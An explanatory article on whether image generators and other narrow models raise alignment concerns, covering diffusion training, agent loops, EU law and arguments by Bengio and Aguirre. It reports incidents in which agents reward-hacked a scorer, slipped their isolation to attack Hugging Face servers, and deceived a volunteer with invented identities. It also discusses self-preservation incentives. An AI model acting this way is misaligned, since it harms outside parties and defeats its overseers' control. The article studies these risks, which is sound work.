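# Whether image generators and other narrow generative models pose alignment concerns

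## How image generators differ from general-purpose agents, and what counts as an alignment concern

An image generator is an AI system that produces pictures from text, other pictures, or both. It is a narrow model, meaning one built for a single kind of task or output. Other narrow models predict the shapes of proteins or compose music. AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of its literature deals with general-purpose agents, which work on many kinds of tasks by planning, using tools such as a web browser, observing the results and continuing. Researchers disagree about whether narrow models are an alignment concern. Some are seriously worried only about agents. Others argue that any trained system can turn out misaligned, that a narrow model can do grave harm while working exactly as intended, or that narrow models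 seldom stay narrow once people extend them and connect them to other software.

Suppose someone types "make a poster for a bake sale". An image generator returns a picture, and the person decides what to do with it. An agent with access to the person's accounts might look up the date in a calendar, produce the poster (quite possibly by calling an image generator), find a spelling mistake in the headline, produce it again, send the file to a print shop and pay. It might then post the picture to a neighbourhood group, answer a question there about nuts, and buy a small advertisement when few people respond. The agent may therefore have spent money and made a claim about allergens before anyone checks what it has done.

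### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. They learn to remove noise during training, then make a picture by cleaning up random noise in many small steps. The usual version is the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which goes back to work by Ho and colleagues.

Training begins with an ordinary picture, $x_0$, which to the computer is a long list of numbers for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A program spoils this picture gradually. At step $t$, as *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) sets out, it shrinks the previous version by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$ and adds random noise with variance $\beta_t$, a small number that the developers choose beforehand. After enough steps only noise remains. Because the steps combine neatly, the program can also jump straight to any stage:

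$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, a separate random draw from a bell curve for every number in the picture, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of all the factors $(1-\beta_i)$ up to step $t$. This product falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ increases. When it is 0.81, the picture has a weight of 0.9 and the noise about 0.44, and a person would still recognise the cupcakes. When it is 0.01, the picture has a weight of 0.1 and the noise about 0.995.

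The neural network's task is to look at the spoiled picture and estimate the noise. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Offset Noise in Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces, in its common simplified form. Averaged over the training pictures, it is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ is its estimate of the noise, given the noisy picture and the step number. The squared double bars stand for the sum, over all pixel values, of the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training pictures, randomly chosen steps and fresh draws of noise. *Generative Models* (2026) points out that the target is all the noise separating $x_t$ from the clean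 picture, not just the small amount added at step $t$.

No network could recover that noise exactly, because many different clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. Squared error is lowest when the network predicts the average of the noise over all those possibilities, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as supervised regression, the statistical method of fitting a curve to known answers. Rearranging the first formula turns an estimate of the noise into an estimate of the clean picture. At high noise that estimate is a blur, an average of very many pictures, so generation proceeds in small steps.

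To make a new picture, the program draws pure noise, $x_T$, and works backwards. *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) presents this as a plain loop from step $T$ down to step 1. In terms of the noise estimate, each pass computes

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

where $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, $z$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. So the program subtracts a little of the estimated noise, rescales, and puts a smaller amount of randomness back.

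The bake sale enters through one more input. Developers train on pictures with captions and give the network a numerical encoding of the caption, $c$, so that its estimate becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. A common refinement, classifier-free guidance, runs the network twice at each step, with the prompt and with an empty prompt ($\varnothing$), and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

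With $w$ above 1, the picture follows the prompt more closely, usually at some cost in variety.

This loss has no term for what happens to the picture afterward, such as whether anyone prints the poster or whether it draws a crowd. Nor is the loss specific to pictures. *Spatio-temporal Latent Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Reduced-order Modeling* (2026) uses the same formula to model physical systems that change over time. Developers often add a later round of training that rewards pictures people like, and this account then needs amending. The many steps of generation are stages of one calculation, though they can suggest otherwise. The operator fixes their number in advance, and no information arrives from outside between the first and the last.

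### Pictures as tokens

In native image generation, a general language model makes the picture itself and does not call a separate image model. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a numbered fragment such as a word or part of a word. Given everything so far, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token; the program picks one, appends it and repeats. If developers add tokens that encode pieces of a picture, the same procedure can produce an image:

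$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\,c)$$

The $y_i$ are the picture's tokens and $c$ is the conversation up to that point. A decoder then turns the finished sequence into pixels. Models that generate each token conditional on the earlier ones are called autoregressive.

The best-known case is the image feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for the feature, contrasts the older DALL·E, a diffusion model, with an autoregressive generator "natively embedded within ChatGPT". With DALL·E 3, the chat model had called the image model as an outside tool, and some user requests never led to a call. A sample picture in OpenAI's launch announcement shows a whiteboard describing a single large transformer (the network design behind most language models) that handles text, pixels and sound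 together. The benefits listed there include world knowledge and better lettering, and the drawbacks include computing effort that does not adapt to the task. The text of a demonstration picture is weak evidence for how a product works inside, though it agrees with the addendum.

Other developers also build image models on language models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) describes a generator based on the general model Gemini 3 Pro, with an output limit of 64,000 tokens. A user who wants a poster still gets one picture per request. But a network that generates images natively can also hold a conversation and, with suitable software, run an agent, whereas the weights of a diffusion model only denoise.

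### The agent's loop

An agent consists of a controller, the part that chooses the next action, and software that carries the action out. Today the controller is usually a language model. At step $t$ it receives a history

$$h_t = (g,\,o_1,\,a_1,\,o_2,\,a_2,\,\dots,\,a_{t-1},\,o_t)$$

in which $g$ is the request, each $o$ an observation and each $a$ an action. From this history the controller produces the next action, $a_t$. The software executes it: it opens a web page, sends a file, makes a payment. Something in the world changes, or fails to, and the result comes back as $o_{t+1}$. The loop runs until the controller outputs a signal to stop, or until a person or a spending limit ends it.

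In the print shop example, the agent uploads the poster, and the shop's website returns an error because the resolution is too low. The controller receives that message as an observation and requests a larger picture, and the second upload succeeds. The agent's next observation depends on how its last action affected other people's computers, and sometimes other people. No step of a diffusion model works this way, because each new $x_{t-1}$ depends only on the previous one, the prompt and some random numbers.

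An agent's mistakes can also spread further than an image generator's. If an image generator puts the wrong date on a poster, the error is in one file that a person will probably read, but an agent that misreads the calendar may repeat the error on fifty printed sheets, in a public post and in a paid advertisement, because each step relies on the earlier mistake. Many designers require approval before the agent pays or publishes, but this safeguard is part of the surrounding software, and another developer may leave it out.

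### Two scales

Image generators differ from general-purpose agents in two ways that discussions often conflate, which are that they perform a narrower range of tasks and that they do not act on their own. A tool AI produces answers or other output on request, and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent takes actions itself. A system can be narrow or general whether it is a tool or an agent.

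| System | Range of tasks | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | One game | A person, if the program only suggests moves; the program, if it plays online |
| Image generator | Pictures of almost any subject | A person |
| Chatbot | Most things that people can do in writing | Mostly a person |
| Coding agent | Software work, and much that software can reach | The system, within the permissions it has |

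The range of tasks a system can do doesn't determine how much it acts on its own. A chess program is about as narrow as a system can be, yet when connected to a chess server it plays whole games without human help, choosing each move in response to its opponent's. A chatbot in its plainest form only returns text, even though it can discuss subjects as different as tax law and pastry.

A model's position on the second scale also depends on the product built around it. The same language model can run a chatbot or a coding agent, with only the surrounding software changed. Image generators have also begun to move slightly along this scale. Google DeepMind had people rate Gemini 3 Pro Image with its search function switched on. A generator that can look something up before it draws does slightly more than turn a prompt into an image, though it is still far from being able to buy advertisements.

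### Three meanings of "alignment"

People who work on image generators often use "alignment" to mean how well a picture matches its prompt or people's taste. If the prompt asks for three red cupcakes and the picture shows four pink ones, alignment is poor. Developers measure the match with human raters, among other methods. Google DeepMind reports Elo scores, a measure of quality borrowed from chess ratings, which rise when raters prefer a model's picture to a rival's. For text rendering, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1198 and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, scored 997. On the standard Elo scale, that gap would mean raters prefer the newer model's picture in about three of four direct comparisons.

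In a broader sense, a system is aligned if it does what its developers and users intended, including what they did not spell out. OpenAI tested whether its generators changed attributes that a prompt implied but did not state, for instance by altering the race of the American founding fathers. The expected attributes appeared in 92% of pictures from DALL·E 3 and 97% of those from GPT-4o's image generation. Developers and users can also want different things. OpenAI added a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist's style, so the system does what OpenAI intended but not what a user making such a request wants.

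In the literature on advanced AI, "alignment" usually has a more demanding meaning, which is that a capable system has no unintended goals. For example, if training had rewarded the bake-sale agent for high attendance, it might buy fake reviews and hide the purchases because its owner would stop them. That would be a much more serious kind of failure than a pink cupcake. The extreme form is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot readily correct or stop it.

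Much of the argument about image generators comes from switching between these meanings. A developer can correctly say that a new training method improves "alignment" because raters like the pictures better, even if a sceptic is also right that the method has no bearing on loss of control. For severe risks, companies have mainly tested the underlying language model. OpenAI states that the image feature triggered no evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for severe risks, beyond those it had already run on GPT-4o. Google DeepMind likewise refers to its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, which reached none of the company's critical capability levels. Both companies appear to have judged that image generation added little to the severe risks. Their procedures mainly test what a model can do, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether it has goals.

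### Misalignment and misuse

Misalignment means that a system's behaviour departs from what its developers or users intended, without anyone asking it to, while misuse means that a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. If the organiser of the bake sale asks for a forged food-hygiene certificate and gets a convincing one, that is misuse, because the generator did what she asked. If she asks for a poster with "a baker" on it and the generator draws a man nearly every time, it is doing something nobody asked for. OpenAI found that when prompts described a person without giving a gender, 79% of the people in GPT-4o's pictures were male, as were 86% of those in DALL·E 3's. The company calls this a shortcoming and says it is working on it.

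The definition also has to account for things a model simply can't do. Google DeepMind warns that small lettering from its model often comes out blurred. The organiser didn't want a blurred price list, but if every such defect counts as misalignment, then every imperfect machine is misaligned and the word is useless. A better rule is to count a failure as misalignment only if the model could have done what people wanted and did something else. By that rule, the blurred price list is a lack of ability. The male bakers are closer to misalignment, since the model can produce a female baker when a user asks for one.

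Safeguards against misuse can themselves cause unwanted behaviour, such as refusing acceptable requests. OpenAI hired outside testers to attack its image generator's safeguards, turned their conversations into an automated test, and scored the system with and without refusals by the chat model. The refusals raised the share of results that broke no content rule from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of acceptable requests that the system fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%. Both effects almost vanished on prompts that imitated ordinary use, where the first share rose from 92.9% to 93.2% and the second fell from 99.6% to 99.3%. The high rate of wrongful refusals seems limited to the borderline requests that testers look for.

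The distinction matters because the two kinds of harm need different remedies. Filters, account bans and criminal law target people who want to do harm, so they don't help when the harm comes from model behaviour that nobody intended. Better training may fix a skewed default, but it doesn't stop a forger whose request the model already follows correctly.

### Where European law puts the boundary

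The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many kinds of downstream system. The definition doesn't include a test for deciding which models qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, give a working criterion. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text.

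Text-to-image models are therefore included, at the same threshold as language models. The Commission concedes that they usually have a narrower range of abilities than language models, because language models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It includes them because they can make a wide variety of pictures and so serve a wide variety of tasks.

One worked example in the guidelines concerns an unnamed image diffusion model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers written as $\theta$ above. Its developers trained it for 200,000 hours of processor time. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation:

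$$200{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (3\times10^{14}) \times 0.5 \approx 1.08\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is slightly above the threshold. Since the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, a model of this size could fall on either side of it. The law firm Freshfields notes that an earlier draft set the threshold at $10^{22}$, which would have covered considerably smaller image models. The final threshold still covers many models. Around the time of publication, the news site The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level of compute and another 126 that might reach it. The threshold was unchanged a year later, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's bulletin *EU AI Act News* (2026).

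The criterion is a presumption, and the guidelines, which do not bind the courts, list exceptions. A model that only sharpens images, only fills in their damaged parts, or only plays chess falls outside the category even at $10^{24}$ FLOP. The Commission bases the category on the range of tasks a model can do, using compute as a rough proxy, and does not consider whether the system acts by itself. A text-to-image model that only returns pictures can therefore share a legal category with the language model inside a coding agent, while a chess program that plays without supervision is excluded.

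The resulting duties mostly concern documentation and copyright. Providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the European Commission says include loss of control. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is in this higher tier if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The billion-parameter diffusion model used about a hundredth of that. An image generator built into a language model above the threshold would be subject to the additional duties along with the rest of the model.

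## The view that only general-purpose agents raise the serious concern

Many researchers who worry about loss of control don't extend that worry to image generators, because they think only an agent with broad abilities could cause such a loss. They accept that generated pictures can do other harm, such as defaming someone or reinforcing a prejudice.

### The three requirements

The argument is easiest to examine as a list of premises and a conclusion:

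1. To escape human control, a system must have goals. It must steadily choose what it does for the sake of some outcome, and keep doing so when people try to stop it.
2. It must be competent in many domains, because the people trying to stop it can cut the power, change passwords, warn each other and call in experts.
3. It must have means of acting, such as running programs, sending messages or spending money.
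4. An image generator has no means of acting beyond returning a picture, and it lacks most or all of the other two.
5. So an image generator cannot, by itself, escape correction.

Each of the first three premises states a necessary condition, so the conclusion follows if an image generator lacks even one of the three. In terms of probability, if $G$, $C$ and $A$ stand for having goals, broad competence and means of acting, then

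$$P(\text{loss of control}) \le \min\{P(G),\,P(C),\,P(A)\}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a one in five chance that image generators have something like goals, but only a one in a million chance that a plain image generator can act on the world unaided. They should put the risk at one in a million or less. Evidence that image models have surprising abilities or odd preferences therefore does little to weaken the conclusion, as long as the third requirement holds.

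The best-known argument for the first premise concerns self-preservation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that staying in operation and gaining control over one's surroundings are useful for almost any goal. If an agent's goal is to fill the hall for the bake sale, its owner can ruin the plan by switching it off a day early. The agent then has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody trained it to value its own survival. A system with no aim beyond the current picture has no such reason.

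The same paper defines terms for the other two requirements. It describes agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. Agency, on this account, is a matter of degree and depends on goal-directedness, intelligence (which includes knowledge and reasoning) and "affordances", the range of actions open to the system. As an example of limited affordances, the paper gives a person with locked-in syndrome, a condition of near-total paralysis, who cannot act on the world however intelligent they are. Competence matters because an agent weaker than the people around it would have to hide its aims until it could win a conflict, and for that it would need skills such as deception, persuasion and programming.

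A blunter defence of the fourth premise rests on the output alone. The intermediate steps by which DALL·E produces an image are hard to follow, but its output is certain to be an image. OpenAI has used related reasoning to rate image models low in some categories of severe risk. The same argument applies to systems with much broader training. DeepMind's Gato, a 2022 model, used a single network to caption pictures, play video games and control a robot arm. It could print a caption on a screen but could not email it, because its programmers had not connected it to email. On this account, programmers fix the set of possible outputs, and greater intelligence does not enlarge it. The one large exception is a system whose output is code that other software runs without human review. Such a system could write an image generator, or open an account with a company that offers one.

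### Scientist AI

If the danger lies in agency, a very capable system without it could in principle be safe. Bengio and colleagues propose building such a system, which they call Scientist AI. A world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. A doctor might ask how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, and the system would give a probability and the reasons for it, but it would not order the drug or enrol patients.

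Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to keep such a system from becoming an agent. Its developers would fix the training objective in advance, so that nothing the system caused in the world could raise its score. They would choose an objective with a single best solution, so that more computing power would bring the system closer to that solution. The system would also answer as if it did not exist or had no influence on the world. This last measure addresses self-fulfilling predictions. A published election forecast can sway voters, so a system rewarded for accuracy might come to favour forecasts that cause the outcomes they predict.

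Plain diffusion training happens to resemble the first two of these measures. Nothing that happens to a finished poster can change the loss, and the squared error has a single best answer for each noisy picture. The resemblance weakens once developers add a round of training that rewards pictures people like, because Bengio and colleagues count the maximising of rewards among the two main routes by which agents become misaligned. (The other is the imitation of humans.)

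Bengio and colleagues also list ways to make an existing agent less dangerous: limit its knowledge to one field, limit the actions it can take, shorten the period over which it can plan, and have a trustworthy non-agentic system check what it proposes to do. An ordinary image generator largely has the first three limits already, though no one designed it for safety. But narrow knowledge is only one of the safeguards they list, and Scientist AI itself would have broad knowledge. They accept a system that knows a great deal so long as it does not pursue goals, and would have less reason to accept a narrow system that did.

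The paper argues for a research plan without equations or a working system to test. It also concedes that people could undo the main safeguard from outside. Someone could ask a Scientist AI what to do next to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Automating those steps with a little software would produce an agent. An ordinary image generator is harder to convert because a picture is usually a poor way to specify what to do next. An older debate over tool AI centered on much the same worry, that people would turn useful tools into agents.

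### Aguirre's three properties

In the executive summary of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. By this he means that it acts independently, adapts to a wide range of tasks, and does mental work well. He thinks existing systems typically fall short on at least one of these. Some are highly capable but narrow, some are general but need constant oversight, and some are autonomous but limited in scope. Humans have all three properties, which is why he thinks a machine with all three could replace people wholesale.

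In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, Aguirre said that today's systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something". That was a fair description of most AI products at the time, and it still fits image generators, but it fits coding agents much less well.

| Requirement | Bengio and colleagues | Aguirre | A plain image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Goal-directedness | Part of autonomy | Training loss ignores anything that happens after the picture |
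| Broad competence | Intelligence | Generality and intelligence | Draws nearly any subject, but cannot carry on a conversation or write a program |
| Means of acting | Affordances | Part of autonomy | Returns a file to whoever asked |

Under the policy Aguirre bases on this distinction, developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would have safe harbours, or legal protections from that liability. He wants governments to prevent the combination and encourage Tool AI, which he thinks could speed up medicine and science while people stay in charge. He grants that tools would also be "highly disruptive", but thinks their risks can be governed like those of other powerful technologies.

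Aguirre's reasons for focusing on general-purpose agents go beyond misalignment. Keep the Future Human also warns of a few companies taking over much of the economy, mass unemployment, and war between states that fear falling behind. Aguirre thinks many of these dangers would remain even if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. A reader who doesn't fear losing control of AI could still agree that general-purpose agents are the more serious concern, because an image generator replaces illustrators and photographers, while an autonomous general system might replace nearly everyone who works at a desk.

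### Why image models get little attention

Writers on alignment often discuss language models but rarely discuss image models. In 2023 a participant in an online discussion offered three possible explanations. Language models may have caught on first, and researchers may have kept using them because their colleagues did. Language models may pose the greater risk, with any alignment risk from an image generator coming only through the component that encodes the text prompt. Or language models may be no riskier and simply easier to study.

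Only the second hypothesis supports the view that image generators are a minor concern. If the first or third is right, the small number of papers on misaligned image models reflects researchers' habits and convenience.

One respondent defended the second hypothesis by comparing machines to animals. Many animals see, move or smell better than humans. They have had these abilities for hundreds of millions of years, yet none has come close to threatening the advantage that language gave humans. The respondent concluded that a machine that masters vision is much less alarming than one that masters language, but applied this only to what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called "orthodox" alignment, which is mainly concerned with machines taking over. For his "reform" camp, which gives more weight to nearer harms, racial bias and pictures designed to fool a vision system are real problems.

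The comparison is suggestive evidence for the second premise, but it has little bearing on the other two. A hawk has goals and a body as well as sharp eyes, so it lacks the kind of broad competence that language made possible. The comparison also concerns seeing, while an image generator produces pictures from instructions written in language. General language models such as GPT-4o have since gained native image generation, so if the risk comes from language, those image generators pose it in full.

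### The engineering argument for well-scoped systems

Some people prefer narrow systems for reasons unrelated to machines escaping human control. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, is mostly an attack on the pursuit of AGI. They trace that pursuit to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century and accuse its backers of using the language of safety to evade accountability for harm to marginalised groups. Bengio and Aguirre would dispute much of this, but Gebru and Torres, like them, want researchers to work on defined tasks. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises their recommendation as work on "well-defined and well-scoped systems".

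Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to do anything at all cannot be properly tested for safety. For a system with a specific application, engineers can specify its purpose, the inputs it will receive, which outputs count as correct and how much error is tolerable. They can then test it on a representative sample of those inputs, much as they would test a bridge against the loads it has to carry. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose system, so nobody can tell whether a set of tests represents them.

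This works well for some narrow models. Researchers can compare a predicted protein structure with one measured in a laboratory, and they can check a program that sharpens photographs against the originals. It works less well for text-to-image models, which accept any sentence as input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80}$ strings of twenty words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Often there is also no single correct output, since thousands of different posters would satisfy the person running the bake sale. The European Commission classed these models as general-purpose because of the variety of pictures they can produce, and that variety also makes the models hard to specify.

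So a model can be narrow in its type of output and still be poorly scoped in the engineering sense. If tests miss a failure in an image generator, the result is still a picture, while a missed failure in an agent might be a payment or a deleted file. That advantage comes from the image generator's limited means of acting, though, and has little to do with the testing argument.

### The agent incidents of July 2026

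For a long time the case against agents rested on theory and staged experiments. In July 2026, agents in two evaluations took unauthorised action against outside organisations and people.

The larger case began at OpenAI, which was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers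 and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Impossible or near-impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI names reward hacking (earning a high score by means the designers did not intend) as a main driver, with agents looking for solutions online. METR, by contrast, found that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked. Both describe agents that assumed the scorer would check how they had found the string. OpenAI's version did not check this, so days of work could not have improved the agents' results.

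The episode meets all three requirements. The agents kept pursuing a score after ordinary methods had failed. They were competent enough to find unknown security flaws, divide the work and coordinate hundreds of participants. They also had the means to act, since they could run code and install software packages, and they used that limited permission to gain internet access. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI described the episode in its technical report as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

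OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Whether it was a loss of control is a matter of degree. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that the agents had been misusing, but by 8 July agents had found a new way to leave messages there. The wider activity continued until a security alert on 19 July. Once staff understood what was happening, they could stop the runs and lock away the model mainly responsible. People had lost control of the agents for some days, largely because they did not know what the agents were doing.

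The second case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 19 in all. In the most serious, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it.

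Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. AISI had deliberately opened internet access for the exercise, so access alone evidently did not produce the behaviour. But these percentages are shaky because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts and material it had left behind. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and some prompts wrongly implied that the agent had to go outside the permitted scope.

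The two cases differ on deception. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on the METR inquiry. In a short summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents at OpenAI worked hard to fool the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. AISI's agent deceived people without being instructed to.

None of the models held responsible is an image generator. OpenAI and METR attribute the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal research model, and Greenblatt says GPT-5.6 Sol contributed roughly 5% of the activity. AISI traced all its cases to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These are general-purpose models, and the testers had given them tools and left them to work unattended.

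That fits the view but supports it less than it first appears to. Neither exercise included an image generator, because a model that only returns pictures cannot attempt the tasks, so no image generator could have been among the systems that misbehaved. The incidents show that systems with goals, broad competence and means of acting can actually overstep their limits, but they are not evidence that a system lacking one of the three would stay within its limits.

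The OpenAI case also damages the simplest version of the argument from outputs. OpenAI had not given its agents open internet access, and they obtained it anyway, so a system that can run code can get beyond the outputs its programmers permitted. An image generator cannot run code to do this. It sets pixel values, and ordinary software turns them into a file, so the model does not control the parts of the file where an attacker would normally hide something harmful.

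### Objections

The most damaging objection to the argument that "only an image comes out" is that people could once have said something similar about language models. A language model produces only text, yet surrounding software was enough to make it the controller of an agent. A test that treated harmless-looking output as a reliable sign of safety would have passed the models behind both July incidents.

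Defenders can answer that text is a special case. Computers already accepted commands, programs and web requests as text, so connecting a language model to them took little work, whereas far less software accepts instructions as images. They can add that when another program does act on an image, that program is the agent and deserves the scrutiny. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the claim depend on how people currently use image models rather than on what the models are, and a new product can change that use without any retraining.

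Bengio and colleagues note that even a system confined to an isolated computer has some ability to affect the world, because its operators read its output and may act on it. People can act on pictures too. A forged photograph of a bank queue could lead customers to withdraw their money, so an image generator also has some ability to affect the world, though a small one. To use that ability for its own ends, it would need a goal that the picture served, some grasp of how people would react, and usually a way to learn whether its first attempt had worked. If a person supplies the purpose and chooses where to post the picture, that is misuse.

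Another objection is that few people have looked for misalignment in image models, and the companies' tests for severe risk have mostly covered the underlying language model. Image generators therefore lack a long record of clean results, which would be reassuring. The defenders' best reply is that their case rests on how the system works, not on test results. A diffusion model receives no outside information between its first step and its last, and in the plain version nothing carries over from one request to the next. An engineer can check both facts without running behavioural tests. This is a good reply to concerns about escape from control, but it doesn't address the suspicion that image models have picked up milder unwanted tendencies, which could show in the pictures and which only testing would reveal.

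The second premise is also open to doubt, because a program apparently does not need broad competence to get out of hand. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine against their owners' wishes, and it may be able to do nothing else. Defenders of the view can reply that a worm does not adapt when people respond to it, so people eventually write a patch that stops it, whereas the loss of control that defenders fear could not be reversed. This reply limits the premise to lasting loss of control, and narrow systems that act by themselves, such as trading programs, remain a real though lesser worry. The objection does not apply to image generators because, unlike worms, they have no means of acting.

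The argument is therefore strongest for a diffusion model that takes a prompt, returns a picture and stops. It weakens as products add search, memory or automatic publishing. When a multimodal model generates images natively, the argument applies only to that use of the model, because the same network can also run an agent.

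## The view that image generators already show alignment failures

On this view, an image generator can be misaligned even if it could never escape human control, because misalignment is a gap between what developers trained a system for and what they wanted from it. Developers can't write "a good picture" as a formula, so they train on something they can measure. Training makes the system do better on that measure, even where the measure differs from what people want. This can happen in a system that doesn't plan, use tools or do many things well. The view is only that unwanted behaviour can arise in a system that makes pictures, and already has, which is a more modest claim than a warning about loss of control.

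Ordinary diffusion training leaves such a gap even before developers add a reward. It produces a network whose pictures resemble the training data, which people seldom want for its own sake. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner et al., 2023) points out that users care about results such as picture quality or, for a model that designs molecules, a drug's effectiveness. It adds that attempts to fit the data more strictly have often made pictures look worse. Most of the documented failures, though, come from a later stage of training, in which developers try to close the gap with a reward.

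### Training on a reward

Reward-based fine-tuning works in rounds. The generator makes a batch of pictures, a program scores each one, and the training program adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. The score is a proxy reward, which means it stands in for what people want. It often comes from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts human ratings or checks a picture against its prompt.

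Diffusion models present an obstacle here. To make a picture more likely, the training program needs to know how likely it is now, and that probability is impractical to compute for a finished picture. Black and colleagues got around this by treating denoising as a sequence of decisions, each with a probability that is easy to compute. They used the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward:

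$$s_t = (c,\,t,\,x_t), \qquad a_t = x_{t-1}, \qquad \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

The state $s_t$ consists of the network's inputs at step $t$, which are the prompt $c$, the step number and the current noisy picture. The action $a_t$ is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each possible action, is the diffusion model. The finished picture receives a reward $r(x_0, c)$, and all earlier steps have a reward of zero.

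Each step adds random noise of a known size to the network's estimate, so the formula for a bell curve gives the step's probability. The training program then changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the change in the weights that would make a given step more likely. Multiplying by the final score gives more weight to steps that led to high-scoring pictures. A single picture can't show which of its steps deserved the credit, but the useful ones stand out over many pictures. Black and colleagues used 50 steps per picture and 256 pictures per round.

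Researchers fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 on several rewards, mostly with prompts about animals. A reward for small files led to pictures with no background and smoothed-over animals. A reward from a program trained on 176,000 human ratings turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings. For a third reward, the researchers had a model called LLaVA describe each picture in words, then scored how closely the description matched the prompt. This helped with prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model had never managed. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like, although the researchers had not intended to reward that.

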